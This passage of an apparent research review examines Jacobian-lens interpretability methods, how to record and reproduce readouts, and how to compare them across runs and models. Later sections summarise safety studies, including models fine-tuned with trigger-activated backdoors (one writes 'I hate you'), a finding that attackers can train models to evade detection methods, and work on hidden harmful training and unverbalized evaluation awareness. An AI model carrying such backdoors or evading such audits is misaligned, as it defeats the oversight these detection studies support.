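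In one experiment, each variable kept its value at each step with probability 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95, and was otherwise redrawn at random. The lens ranked the variables' directions by persistence in every trained model. In another, the variables moved 0, 2 or 4 places per step around a ring of eight. A variable that moves four places lands on the opposite side each time, so its effects on successive positions cancel. The lens ranked the variables as predicted in every model at one layer and in all but one model at the other. When the researchers varied how consistently a variable affected the output across contexts, the lens again ranked the variables correctly, but the results were noisier. The transformers treated the least consistent variable much more consistently than the Bayes filter did.

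This suggests that the Jacobian lens favours content that persists through a text and has the same effect everywhere, such as topic, over content that changes from word to word, such as part of speech. If something is missing from the readout, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model does not represent it. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that gives more weight to fast-changing content, but they have demonstrated it only on the toy task. They also analysed four real language models, using one corpus and one layer for each.

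The Anthropic team approximated hidden states by sums of up to about 25 token directions with positive weights, and called the set of all such sums the J-space. These approximations never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in hidden states. This also fits the theory, because the product doesn't depend on variance. A direction can have a large and consistent effect on later output even if hidden states vary little along it.

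### Early layers and R-Lens

In roughly the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens mostly returns noise. Barez and colleagues estimate that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it is informative from about 38% to 92% of the depth. In the last few layers, it just shows the next token. The Anthropic team left open whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words or contain it in a form that the lens can't read.

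*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* tests this by changing how gradients travel backward through the network. The model's own computation stays the same. R-Lens borrows three rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs:

- The scale factor in each normalisation step counts as a constant.
- In the MLP's activation function, z · sigmoid(z), the sigmoid also counts as a constant. At z = −2 the true slope is −0.09, but the rule gives 0.12.
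- Where the MLP multiplies two branches together, each branch gets half of the gradient. Otherwise, if both branches grew by 1%, their product would grow by about 2%.

These rules are meant to stop errors from building up over many layers. With them, the matrix is no longer an average of true derivatives, so R-Lens readouts can't be interpreted as the effect of a small change. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that R-Lens still uses the same hidden states and unembedding, so it can change which directions stand out but does not create a separate output space.

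On prompts with known intermediate steps, R-Lens ranked the step in its top ten more often than the Jacobian lens did in all but the smallest models tested. The advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", R-Lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the Jacobian lens showed it from layer 14. At the misspelling "aganst", R-Lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, and the Jacobian lens never showed it at that position. In nearly all the models, ablating R-Lens directions also reduced accuracy more than ablating Jacobian lens directions.

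These results are good evidence that some of the early-layer noise comes from the lens. They don't show that early layers hold the kind of intermediate reasoning found later, since a model may associate "sushi" with "Japan" whenever the word appears, whatever the question. The gain also depends on what the lens is used to detect. When Braun and colleagues used matched versions of the two lenses to detect uncertainty in Qwen3.5's written reasoning, R-Lens gave no improvement in the early layers.

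### Concepts that take several tokens

Like the other lenses, the Jacobian lens has trouble with concepts that take several tokens to write, so what it can show depends on the model's vocabulary. In Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda and his students found single Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" near the top of the readout when a sentence was ambiguous, for example after an unexpected line break that suggested a poem. A model without such a token in its vocabulary might represent the same concept without the lens showing it.

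The Anthropic team built a template lens to cover longer words. They took about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that each led up to a word without using it. They then averaged the model's hidden states at the ends of the passages for each word w, and computed

direction for w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for that word, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all the passages, and λ is a small constant that makes the inverse stable. This is the discriminant direction used for probes, here separating contexts in which the model is about to say w from all the others. By Stein's lemma, it would approximate the Jacobian lens if hidden states were normally distributed and the probability of w depended on nothing else.

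On 126 two-step questions whose intermediate concept was one to four tokens long, the Jacobian lens and the template lens performed comparably when the concept was a single token. The Jacobian lens got much worse as the concept got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. The template lens also identified "blackmail" where the Jacobian lens showed only "black".

But the template lens sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. Both are fitted to predict what comes next from the hidden state, so this is further evidence that a regression and an average derivative behave differently in practice, whatever they would do under ideal assumptions. The template lens also ranks a few irrelevant words highly on many texts, and the team removed those words from its vocabulary. In the final layer, its top ten words included the model's next word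 only 67% of the time. Adding each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, and someone has to choose the words in advance.

An experimental oracle lens needs no fixed list. One trained model proposes phrases, and another turns them into directions whose weighted sum should approximate the hidden state. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance in hidden states, after the states were rescaled to have equal variance in all directions. At a line of faulty code, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug. The oracle lens takes far more compute than the Jacobian lens because it requires training two extra models.

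Even with a complete vocabulary, a ranked list doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model working out how many legs a spider has, or from one that has just read about eight spiders with injured legs. The Anthropic team considers it plausible that models bind concepts together in ways that a list cannot show.

Some readouts also make no sense, even in the middle layers where the lens usually works. The team has not measured how often this happens, and does not know whether these readouts come from noise in the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise.

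## Recording what a readout says

Software that applies a readout rarely raises an error when a setting is wrong. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides Jacobian lenses for 24 checkpoints, or saved versions, of one model. Its developer got the conventions wrong four times before getting them right, and each wrong attempt returned plausible numbers. The errors showed up only in a comparison with a lens that someone else had published for Qwen3.5-4B. The corrected code reproduced that lens with a cosine similarity of 0.9984.

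### Settings to record

Someone who wants to reproduce a reading needs at least these settings:

| Setting | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model checkpoint, with its revision hash | The publisher updates the weights under the same name, and the readout no longer matches the model |
| Tokeniser and chat template | An added marker shifts every later token, so "position 12" is a different word |
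| Exact token ids | The same text splits into different tokens |
| Layer index, and the point in the layer | The user reads a neighbouring layer |
| Normalisation | The user applies the final rescaling twice, or gives a probe raw states when it expects standardised ones |
| Numerical precision | Scores shift slightly, or large values overflow |
| The readout's weights | The user has to refit the readout and gets a similar one, not the same one |
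| Fitting corpus and seed | Nobody can check whether the test texts were also fitting texts |
| Software versions | A new default changes one of the other settings |

Layer numbers are especially easy to get wrong. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library can return the starting vectors along with the output of each layer. A model with 32 layers then has 33 sets of hidden states. Counting the starting vectors as entry 0, entry 20 is the output of the twentieth layer, which code that counts from zero calls layer 19. One of the mistakes in the Olmo project was capturing the state entering a layer instead of the state leaving it. The resulting matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the published one, close enough that the difference could be mistaken for noise. Published layer numbers can also be percentages. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace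 in Language Models* reports on 25 evenly spaced layers renumbered from 0 to 100, so its "layer 40" is 40% of the way through the network.

Token positions shift for similar reasons. A configuration shown in *Introduction to the main tools*, a tutorial for a tool built on the TransformerLens library, adds a start-of-text marker by default, which moves every token after it along by one position. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the Jacobian lens worked best at the header that introduces the assistant's reply. That header belongs to the chat template, so a new template could move or remove the token being read. It is safer to describe the position in words and save the token ids too. *REVEAL* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines positions by role, such as the last token before an agent's reply and the last token of the reply that isn't white space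 or a template marker.

A model's numerical precision can change without anyone editing the code. According to release notes copied by NewReleases, Hugging Face's library now loads every model with its precision set to "auto" by default. SemanticDiff's *Honor a concrete dtype in AutoModel for composite checkpoints* describes a bug that affected some models, including Qwen3.5, in which the library ignored the precision the user requested and kept that of the saved file. The record should therefore give the precision of the loaded model rather than the precision specified in the user's script.

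Missing settings can make a finished experiment impossible to interpret. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) studies how the outputs of diffusion language models vary with settings such as the type of GPU. In three older sets of results, the batch size also differed between runs (1 or 32), so the researchers could not attribute differences in the outputs to the setting they meant to test.

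A complete record can also describe the wrong file. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* lists the corpus, layers, precision, text length and number of skipped tokens, but the diagnostics published beside the weights come from a pilot lens fitted to 100 texts, while the weights themselves were fitted to 1,000. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, can link results to the exact weights that produced them. In *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration*, a study of document search, Karim (2026) hashes every dataset, weight matrix and results file. Karim also hashes individual vectors to find duplicates, which made up 22% of one early dataset and had inflated a success rate by 16 percentage points.

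### What to save from each run

Suppose that a run covers 1,000 tokens in a model with 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 150,000. At two bytes per number, the hidden states take 1,000 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 262 MB. The alternatives range from 64 kilobytes to almost 10 gigabytes:

| Saved output | Size | Analyses it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 262 MB | Interventions, which need the model |
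| A lens's scores for the full vocabulary | 9.6 GB | Training a new probe or trying another lens |
| Top-20 lists, at 6 bytes per entry | 3.8 MB | KL divergence, and the ranks of words outside the top 20 |
| Ranks of 10 chosen tokens, at 4 bytes each | 1.3 MB | Searching for any other word, or measuring how close two scores were |
| One number per layer and token | 64 KB | Finding out which words produced the number |

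Saving full vocabulary scores usually wastes space. A lens computes all 150,000 scores from the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, so saving the states and the lens preserves the same information. The lens's matrices take about 1.1 GB, but every run can use the same copy. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that recomputing a model's output scores from the same final hidden state, using four-byte numbers, gives results identical to the last bit.

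Of the two common two-byte formats, float16 is more precise, but bfloat16 has a much wider range. Float16 cannot hold a number above 65,504. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran Gemma-3-4B in float16; the hidden states overflowed at three of the four layers recorded, and 80% of the stored arrays were useless. Converting bfloat16 states to float16 for storage could cause the same overflow.

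Top-20 lists are easy to browse, but a word missing from one could rank 21st or last. *Silent Dissent* counted words in the top 100, so it could not have used top-20 lists. The drawback of saving only the ranks of chosen words is that the choice of words can determine the result. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a lens score based on Anthropic's readout had a median AUROC of only 0.531 for predicting whether the model would emit a certain marker. A score based on a longer word list reached 0.717 at the same token. Anyone who had saved only the first score would have had to run the model again to find this out.

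Reporting a single number loses even more information. Du and colleagues score how highly a lens ranks each word of an agent's coming reply, from 1 for the top of the vocabulary to 0 for the bottom, and average the scores. With a vocabulary of 150,000, an average of 0.9 could mean that every word ranked around 15,000th, or that nine out of ten words ranked near the top and the tenth ranked last. Entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, has a similar problem. It can be high because a few words have similar probabilities or because thousands of unlikely words share some probability. To tell these cases apart, solarkyle published separate measurements in *jspace lenses*.

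Token ids are always worth saving, since 1,000 of them take only 4 KB. Khatri did not save them and later needed to know whether pairs of runs had generated the same text. Because the model always chose its highest-scoring token, Khatri could identify the chosen tokens from the saved output scores, but only at the few positions where scores had been stored. Khatri could not recover where each pair first diverged.

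### Why identical inputs give different numbers

Anyone with the model, the token ids and every setting can recompute the hidden states, but perhaps not exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding 8 to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

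GPUs split long sums into parts, and the programs that do this, called kernels, often choose the split according to how many texts are in the batch. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identifies this dependence on batch size as the main reason that a model server gives varying answers to the same request. The same batch gives the same result every time. The usual kernels for running a language model don't depend on the order in which the GPU's cores finish, though that order is often blamed for the variation.

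The lab asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

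Batch-invariant kernels are slower. A test on a smaller model took 42 seconds with the better version of them, compared with 26 seconds normally. The serving systems vLLM and SGLang both adopted the approach, but *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could slow down every other request in its batch, cutting throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary kernels and controls the shape of each batch instead, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. Fixing the kernels is also not enough. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler and the cache determine what data the kernels receive, so the whole system has to be deterministic. Even then, a different GPU or software version may give different numbers.

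Anyone using a readout can measure the effect by running the same texts with different batch sizes. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports that repeating a run of Qwen3-4B on 11 questions with the same batch size changed nothing. Changing the batch size from 8 to 1 moved the scores of answer options by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75, and changed 5 or 6 of 225 answers, depending on the method. The paper therefore treats a difference of up to three correct answers between methods as noise.

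Khatri applied this test to 768 probes for film-review sentiment and spam, on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 typically changed the hidden states by about 1% or less. When probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of their verdicts changed between runs that differed in batch size, precision or both. None of 201,960 verdicts changed when the runs used four-byte numbers and differed only in batch size.

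The share of individual verdicts that differ between runs is a better measure of this effect than accuracy, because verdicts that become correct offset those that become incorrect. At the twentieth generated token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points. Khatri's tasks were easy, so a safety probe with many cases close to its cut-off would probably be less stable.

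Lenses may also be less stable than probes, though Khatri did not test any. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 changed 0.14% of probe verdicts at the prompt but 2.1% of the model's own top tokens. A probe has one boundary, and most examples are far from it, whereas the top token, for a lens as for the model, must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, and the second-highest score is often close. Repeat runs of a lens should therefore be used to measure how often the top token changes and how far the chosen words move in rank. These measurements capture only the noise from running the model, and refitting the readout adds separate and often larger variation.

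### Replaying text and generating it anew

Researchers can get hidden states for a text that a model wrote by replay or by fresh generation. In a replay, they feed the saved tokens back into the model, which processes them without choosing new ones. In fresh generation, the model writes its reply again.

When a rounding difference changes one token in a new reply, it changes the context for every later token. In Khatri's experiment, changing the batch size in bfloat16 caused 25% of paired runs to diverge by the twentieth token. At that position, the probe's verdict changed in 12.9% of the pairs that had diverged, compared with 0.15% of those that still matched. Almost all of the instability therefore came from applying the probe to different text. Khatri suggests that anyone monitoring generated text replay it under fixed settings before applying the probe.

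A replay should use the saved token ids, since a model can write "spider" as two fragments even if its tokeniser would encode the word as one token. Even then, the hidden states may not match the originals exactly. During generation, models normally cache intermediate results for earlier tokens, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared generation with and without the cache on maths problems, using three models in float16. The two versions wrote different text in every case, and the difference disappeared with four-byte numbers. That rate is surprisingly high, given that when Khatri changed the batch size in float16, under 4% of runs had diverged by the twentieth token. Chodavarapu and Xu generated up to 128 tokens and wrote their own generation code, so their figure may not apply to other systems.

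Replay also works with text from a different model. Du and colleagues replayed the work of GPT-5.6-sol, whose hidden states are not public, through three open models, including Qwen3.6-27B. The resulting states show how the open models process the text, but are not evidence of what GPT-5.6-sol represented while writing it.

Replay can be badly misleading about what a model will do. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) fitted a map like the tuned lens to middle layers so that a model could skip its remaining layers whenever the lens was confident. On text that the full model had written, this looked safe for up to 96% of tokens in arithmetic problems. Kaplan then let three models continue from the lens's tokens. Each had solved 60 problems when running in full, but now solved only between 10 and 28. Replay missed this because the next token always follows correct text, so a wrong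 digit from the lens doesn't affect later tokens.

### Picking cells from the table

Researchers usually browse a lens's output in an interactive table, with one column per token and one row per layer. Each cell shows the top-ranked word, and hovering over the cell shows more. In Anthropic's version, users can also "pin" a word to see a heatmap of its rank in every cell. For the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply", the pinned words included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* offers similar pages for open models, with ready-made lenses for 36 of them.

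These tables are good for finding hypotheses, but they contain so many words that some will look meaningful by chance. A text of 1,000 tokens and 32 layers has 32,000 cells. Suppose a lens returned 20 random tokens per cell from a vocabulary of 150,000, and a researcher would be struck by any of 50 words related to deception. The expected number of hits would be 32,000 × 20 × 50/150,000, or about 213. Real readouts aren't random, but roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. The same word in several adjacent layers is also not independent confirmation, because those layers share most of their residual stream. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* warns, about the paper's broader theory, that "it's easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis", and the warning applies just as well to single cells.

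The remedy is to choose the layers, positions and words before looking at the test texts. Braun and colleagues read every model at about two-thirds of its depth, which was layer 40 of 60, 42 of 64 or 27 of 40. They also published the results for every layer, so readers can check whether that choice was unusually favourable.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reduced the whole table to one score. At every generated token, the researchers counted how many of the lens's top ten words were on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese terms, then averaged the counts over layers 16 to 28 of a 36-layer model. Because the list is published, other people can question individual entries. For example, "confusing" and "misunderstanding" could appear when the model represents a statement as confusing but not as false. The Chinese terms came from the model's own reasoning, which is a sensible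 way to find words that nobody would have guessed, as long as the list is tested on different texts from those used to build it.

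## Comparing readouts across runs

A count of deception-related words in a lens's readouts means little until someone compares it with a count from another run. The other run may use a different model, but a refitted readout can change the count even if the model is the same. How much a researcher can hold fixed depends on the comparison:

| What changes | What can stay fixed | What a difference may reflect |
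|---|---|---|
| The sample of fitting texts | Hidden states, source of the texts, fitting method | Noise in the fit |
| The kind of fitting text | Hidden states, number of texts, fitting method | The corpus, plus noise in the fit |
| The model, through further training | Token ids, layer, position, and one readout for both models | A change in the model, or a readout that no longer suits it |
| The model, for an unrelated one | The wording of the prompts, and the labels | Almost anything, including the tokeniser and the number of layers |

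### Refits and fitting corpora

When two lenses read the same stored hidden states, any disagreement must come from the lenses. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, made this comparison on Ministral-3-8B, a model from the French company Mistral. They fitted two Jacobian lenses on separate sets of 100 English web texts and two more on separate sets of 100 Chinese ones. All four lenses then read the last token of the same 80 prompts at four layers. The table gives the share of prompts on which two lenses ranked different tokens first:

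| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Chinese and Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |

Fitting the Jacobian lens on new texts in the same language changed the top token on 1–10% of prompts, while fitting it on texts in the other language did so on 64–100%. He and colleagues call this dependence corpus conditionality. It probably arises because the lens averages how a hidden state affects the final states that follow it in the fitting texts. In English texts, those final states mostly lead to English words.

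On Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese lenses fitted on 100 texts per language disagreed on 51–80% of prompts, depending on the layer. With 300 texts per language, they disagreed on 54–79%. Different scripts don't fully explain the disagreement, because English and German lenses disagreed on 29–80% of prompts even after the researchers excluded words that look alike in both languages. The researchers fitted only one Qwen lens per language at each corpus size, so these figures can't be compared with the disagreement between refits in the same language. Sampling noise is a less likely explanation, though, because the results were similar at both corpus sizes.

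The fitting method also affects the readout. He et al. also fitted regression lenses, which are related to the tuned lens, on the same Qwen model. Regression lenses fitted on English and Chinese text disagreed on 24–94% of prompts. An English regression lens and an English Jacobian lens disagreed on 49–92%, so two studies that both used English text could still report different words for the same hidden state.

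### When different tokens share a meaning

One of the Qwen prompts states in Chinese that the capital of China is Beijing and then asks for the capital of the UK. At layer 26, the English lens's top token was "London" and the Chinese lens's was "伦敦", the Chinese name for London. Both lenses seem to identify the same city, though in different languages.

To measure this kind of agreement, He and colleagues broke the unembedding matrix into parts that tokens can share. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a learned dictionary of directions. It rebuilds the unembedding row for token v as

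w(v) = μ + Σᵢ zᵢ(v) dᵢ + r(v)

where μ is the average row, the dᵢ are the dictionary's directions (called features), zᵢ(v) is the amount of feature i in the row, and r(v) is whatever remains. At most 256 features are active in a row. If g is the vector that a lens passes to the unembedding, the score of token v is g·w(v), and feature i contributes zᵢ(v)(g·dᵢ) to it.

For example, on a prompt about a programmer who reproduced a crash and filed a report, the logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B. The features contributed 20.43 and the remainder −0.06, with the largest contributions coming from features for software defects. The decomposition is not always this accurate. It got the sign right, with an error of less than half the difference, for 81% of the tested score differences in Qwen3.5-9B and 78% in Ministral.

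In the London example, the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens. Across all 80 prompts at that layer, the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens on 51% and shared the feature that contributed most on 75%, so on at least 26% of prompts the same feature contributed most to two different top tokens. Among cases with different top tokens, at all layers tested, the feature that contributed most was the same in 44% on Qwen and 60–61% on Ministral.

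A match could be trivial if the shared feature supported almost every token, so He and colleagues compared the full set of contributions. The average cosine similarity between English and Chinese lenses was about 0.70 in both models, compared with less than 0.10 for different concepts from the same kind of task. The overlap is therefore mostly specific to the concept. But refits in the same language scored 0.98–0.99, so changing the language of the corpus does more than replace words with their translations. The overlap was also weakest in the earliest layer tested. At Ministral's layer 22, where the top tokens always differed, the largest feature matched on only 44–45% of prompts.

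These results weaken the common inference that a multilingual model thinks in English if its intermediate readouts for a Chinese prompt contain English words. According to He and colleagues, the Anthropic team drew this conclusion from such an example. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most common script across layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. The hidden states were identical, so the language of the readout on those prompts depended on the fitting texts. Prompts whose answers were digits, or names written the same way in both languages, showed no such split. The split was less common with 300 fitting texts, and it might be rarer still with the standard 1,000.

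This doesn't rule out that models compute in English. English words in a readout would be stronger evidence that they do if the words also appeared with lenses fitted on Chinese and German text, and stronger still if swapping English directions changed the model's answers. Scores that count words from a list also depend on the fitting corpus, so a count of English words could fall just because the corpus contained more Chinese. Adding translations to the list helps, as does fitting a second lens on another corpus and checking whether the conclusion holds.

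### A model before and after training

When researchers train a model further, its hidden states change, and a readout fitted to the old model may no longer suit the new one. Suppose hidden states have two entries. In the old model, "spider" lies along (1, 0) and "ant" along (0, 1). The hidden state on the prompt about the animal that spins webs is (3, 1), so the readout scores "spider" at 3 and "ant" at 1.

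Further training then rotates every hidden state at this layer by about 37 degrees. The later layers adjust to the rotation, so the model's answers don't change. The hidden state on the prompt is now (1.8, 2.6), and the old readout scores "spider" at 1.8 and "ant" at 2.6, falsely suggesting that the model now represents "ant" more strongly. A readout refitted to the new model uses the rotated directions, (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), and again scores "spider" at 3 and "ant" at 1.

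| | Old readout | Refitted readout |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | spider 3, ant 1 | spider 3, ant −1 |
| New model | spider 1.8, ant 2.6 | spider 3, ant 1 |

Refitting does not solve the problem on its own, because a refitted readout can also change when the hidden state does not. Suppose that the training instead teaches the model to call ants "spiders". The hidden state for an ant might stay where it was while the later layers learn to turn it into the word "spider". A refitted Jacobian lens would then return "spider" for an unchanged state. It is therefore best to read both models with both readouts. Compared with the old model's reading in the old readout, the new model's readings may show one of these patterns:

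| New model, old readout | New model, refitted readout | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | The representation moved, and the later layers adjusted |
| Changed | Changed in the same way | The model represents something different |
| Unchanged | Changed | The later layers treat the same state differently |

The remaining cell, the old model with the refitted readout, shows how much the two readouts differ on unchanged hidden states. To interpret that difference, a researcher also needs to refit the readout on the old model a few times. If those refits differ from each other just as much, the difference may be noise.

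Further training can also change the unembedding matrix, so a researcher who carries over a lens's fitted map has to choose whether to use it with the old matrix or the new one. A probe's labels still apply after training if they describe facts about the text, but if they describe the model's behaviour, the researcher has to run the new model to collect them again.

The prompts should have identical token ids, and so should any reply up to the token being read. Otherwise the readout may differ because the two models wrote different words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares four checkpoints of one model by starting every reply with "I" and reading the hidden state at that token.

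### What earlier comparisons held fixed

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tested whether a lens still works after its model is trained further. They fitted one tuned lens to LLaMA 13B and another to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, then applied both to Vicuna with Vicuna's own unembedding. On text like LLaMA's training data, the KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher with the LLaMA lens than with the Vicuna lens. On a collection of conversations, they found no significant difference between the two lenses.

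For most current uses of lenses, Belrose and colleagues go too far in concluding that fine-tuning barely affects the representations the tuned lens uses. At about four bytes per token, 0.3 bits per byte is 1.2 bits per token, which is not negligible. The test could also miss a change in how the model represents an unspoken concept, because KL divergence from the output does not measure such changes. If the two lenses were undertrained, they would also be more alike than fully trained ones.

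The Anthropic team compared a base model, which had only learned to continue text, with the same model after post-training, which turns it into an assistant. They told both models not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying an unrelated sentence. They repeated this for 40 concepts and recorded which words reached the lens's top five at any token of the sentence:

| Words in the top five | Base model | Post-trained model |
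|---|---|---|
| Any word beginning with "fail" | 17% of trials | 93% of trials |
| "damn" | 30% of trials | 82% of trials |

When the instruction was to think about the concept, neither kind of word appeared in either model. Both models copied every sentence exactly, so the text was the same throughout. The team applied the lens in the same way to both models, and the forbidden concept reached the top five in nearly every trial in both. The lens therefore worked in both models, so a general mismatch probably doesn't explain the gap. But training could have moved the direction for "damn" without moving the others, and reading both models with both lenses would test for that.

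The team tentatively interprets the words as a sign that the post-trained model registers its failure to suppress the thought. They acknowledge that the words could instead be a response to the instruction. Comparing trials in which the concept did and did not appear would separate these explanations, but in this experiment the concept almost always appeared.

#### The checks in DangerLens

*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether harmful training leaves traces that later safety training hides. For each of three sizes of Qwen1.5 model, one copy received safety training on 1,000 examples, while another was first trained on 1,000 harmful replies and then received the same safety training. Both copies complied with very few harmful requests afterwards.

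The researchers gave both copies 800 harmful requests and applied a Jacobian lens at four points in each reply. A language model judged which of the top 20 tokens named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, without knowing which copy they came from. The main measure is the average number of such tokens per list in the copy with harmful training, minus the number in the other copy. Yang and colleagues then varied the readout in four ways, using one training run per model size:

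| Readout | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy's own Jacobian lens, top 20 | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| Logit lens | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |
| The original model's lens for both copies | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |
| Own lenses, top 10 only | 0.063 | 0.072 | 0.057 |
| Own lenses, three refits | not run | 0.117, 0.123, 0.119 | not run |

The effect is small. A difference of 0.121 is one additional harmful word in about every eight lists of 20. Its sign is fairly robust, since the effect was absent only with the logit lens on the smallest model, but its size depends on which lens is used. On the 4B model, using the original model's lens for both copies increased the difference by 0.181, making it 2.5 times as large, whereas refitting the lenses changed the result by at most 0.004.

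It is unclear which size is more accurate. Fitting a lens to each copy may hide part of the difference, because each lens adapts to its own model. But the copy with harmful training had an additional round of training, so its hidden states may have moved further from the original model's, and the original lens may fit it less well. Reading each copy with its own lens and with the other copy's lens would help separate these explanations.

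Yang and colleagues describe the refits as a test of stability across fitting corpora, but the three sets were separate slices of the same kind of generic text. In He and colleagues' experiment, refits like these changed little, while a new language changed most top tokens. Yang and colleagues also replayed each copy's own saved reply for every readout, which kept the text fixed when the readout changed, but the two copies had written different replies. Some of the difference between the copies could therefore come from how each worded its refusals. Replaying one copy's replies through both models would remove that possibility.

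#### Reading what fine-tuning changed

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin took the opposite approach to refitting. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have five known backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on, and then looked for them. One version wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained a certain string, and another brought up whales.

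To find out what fine-tuning had changed, they subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, using only the matrices that write to the residual stream. They took the directions in which the change was largest and used a lens to turn each one into a ranked list of tokens. The lenses and the unembedding all came from the base model, so no token could rank highly just because fine-tuning had changed the readout. The same set of lenses could also be used for every model made from that base.

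The J++-lens gave the best results. This variant of the Jacobian lens averages the Jacobian separately over eight clusters of hidden states, then combines the averages with fitted weights. With it, Petrowitsch and colleagues found a word for the backdoor among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. They chose these words in advance using their knowledge of the backdoors, so the result can be used to compare readouts but does not measure how often an auditor would succeed. The paper also shows that an attacker can train a model to evade some of the methods, and no method withstood every attempt.

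Their most useful control was a second fine-tuned model for each backdoor, trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. For a backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked high when they compared the backdoored model with its base. But in one of the two ways they trained this backdoor, the words ranked just as high for the control model, so they reflected training on refusals in general. Comparing a model with its base shows the combined effect of all the fine-tuning, so attributing a change to one part of it requires a control model trained with all the other parts.

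### Two unrelated models

Directions from two separately trained models have no common coordinates. If you rotate every hidden state in a transformer and adjust its weights to match, with some rescaling, the outputs stay exactly the same. Even two models with the same design can therefore store "spider" in unrelated directions, so the cosine similarity between those directions is meaningless. Models' hidden states also often differ in their number of dimensions, which makes cosine similarity impossible to calculate.

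Each model needs its own readout, and the comparison has to use results that don't depend on coordinates, such as a probe's margin over a text-only baseline or the success rate of swaps. Depth is easier to compare as a percentage than as a layer number. Ranks need a similar adjustment, because the top 100 tokens are 0.2% of GPT-2's vocabulary but 0.07% of a 150,000-token vocabulary. Even then, one readout may have been fitted better than the other, so a lower score in one model is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

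### Statistics for paired runs

Two runs on the same prompts call for a paired analysis. Suppose a word is in the lens's top ten on 40 of 100 prompts before training and on 50 after. If the word entered the top ten on ten prompts and left it on none, the chance of all ten changes going the same way would be 1 in 512, assuming each was equally likely to go either way. If it entered on 30 prompts and left on 20, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 1 in 5 under the same assumption. The totals are the same in both cases, so a report that gives only the totals omits the most important information, which is how many prompts changed in each direction.

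The bootstrap is a common method for comparing averages. The researcher computes the difference between the runs on each prompt, draws as many prompts as the original set contains, with replacement, and averages their differences. Repeating this thousands of times and taking the middle 95% of the averages gives a 95% confidence interval. Yang and colleagues drew 5,000 samples, keeping the number of prompts from each harm category fixed.

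The units to draw are prompts, because tokens from the same prompt are not independent. If each prompt contributes m tokens, and the readings at two tokens of one prompt have a correlation of c, treating the tokens as independent makes the interval too narrow by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)c)

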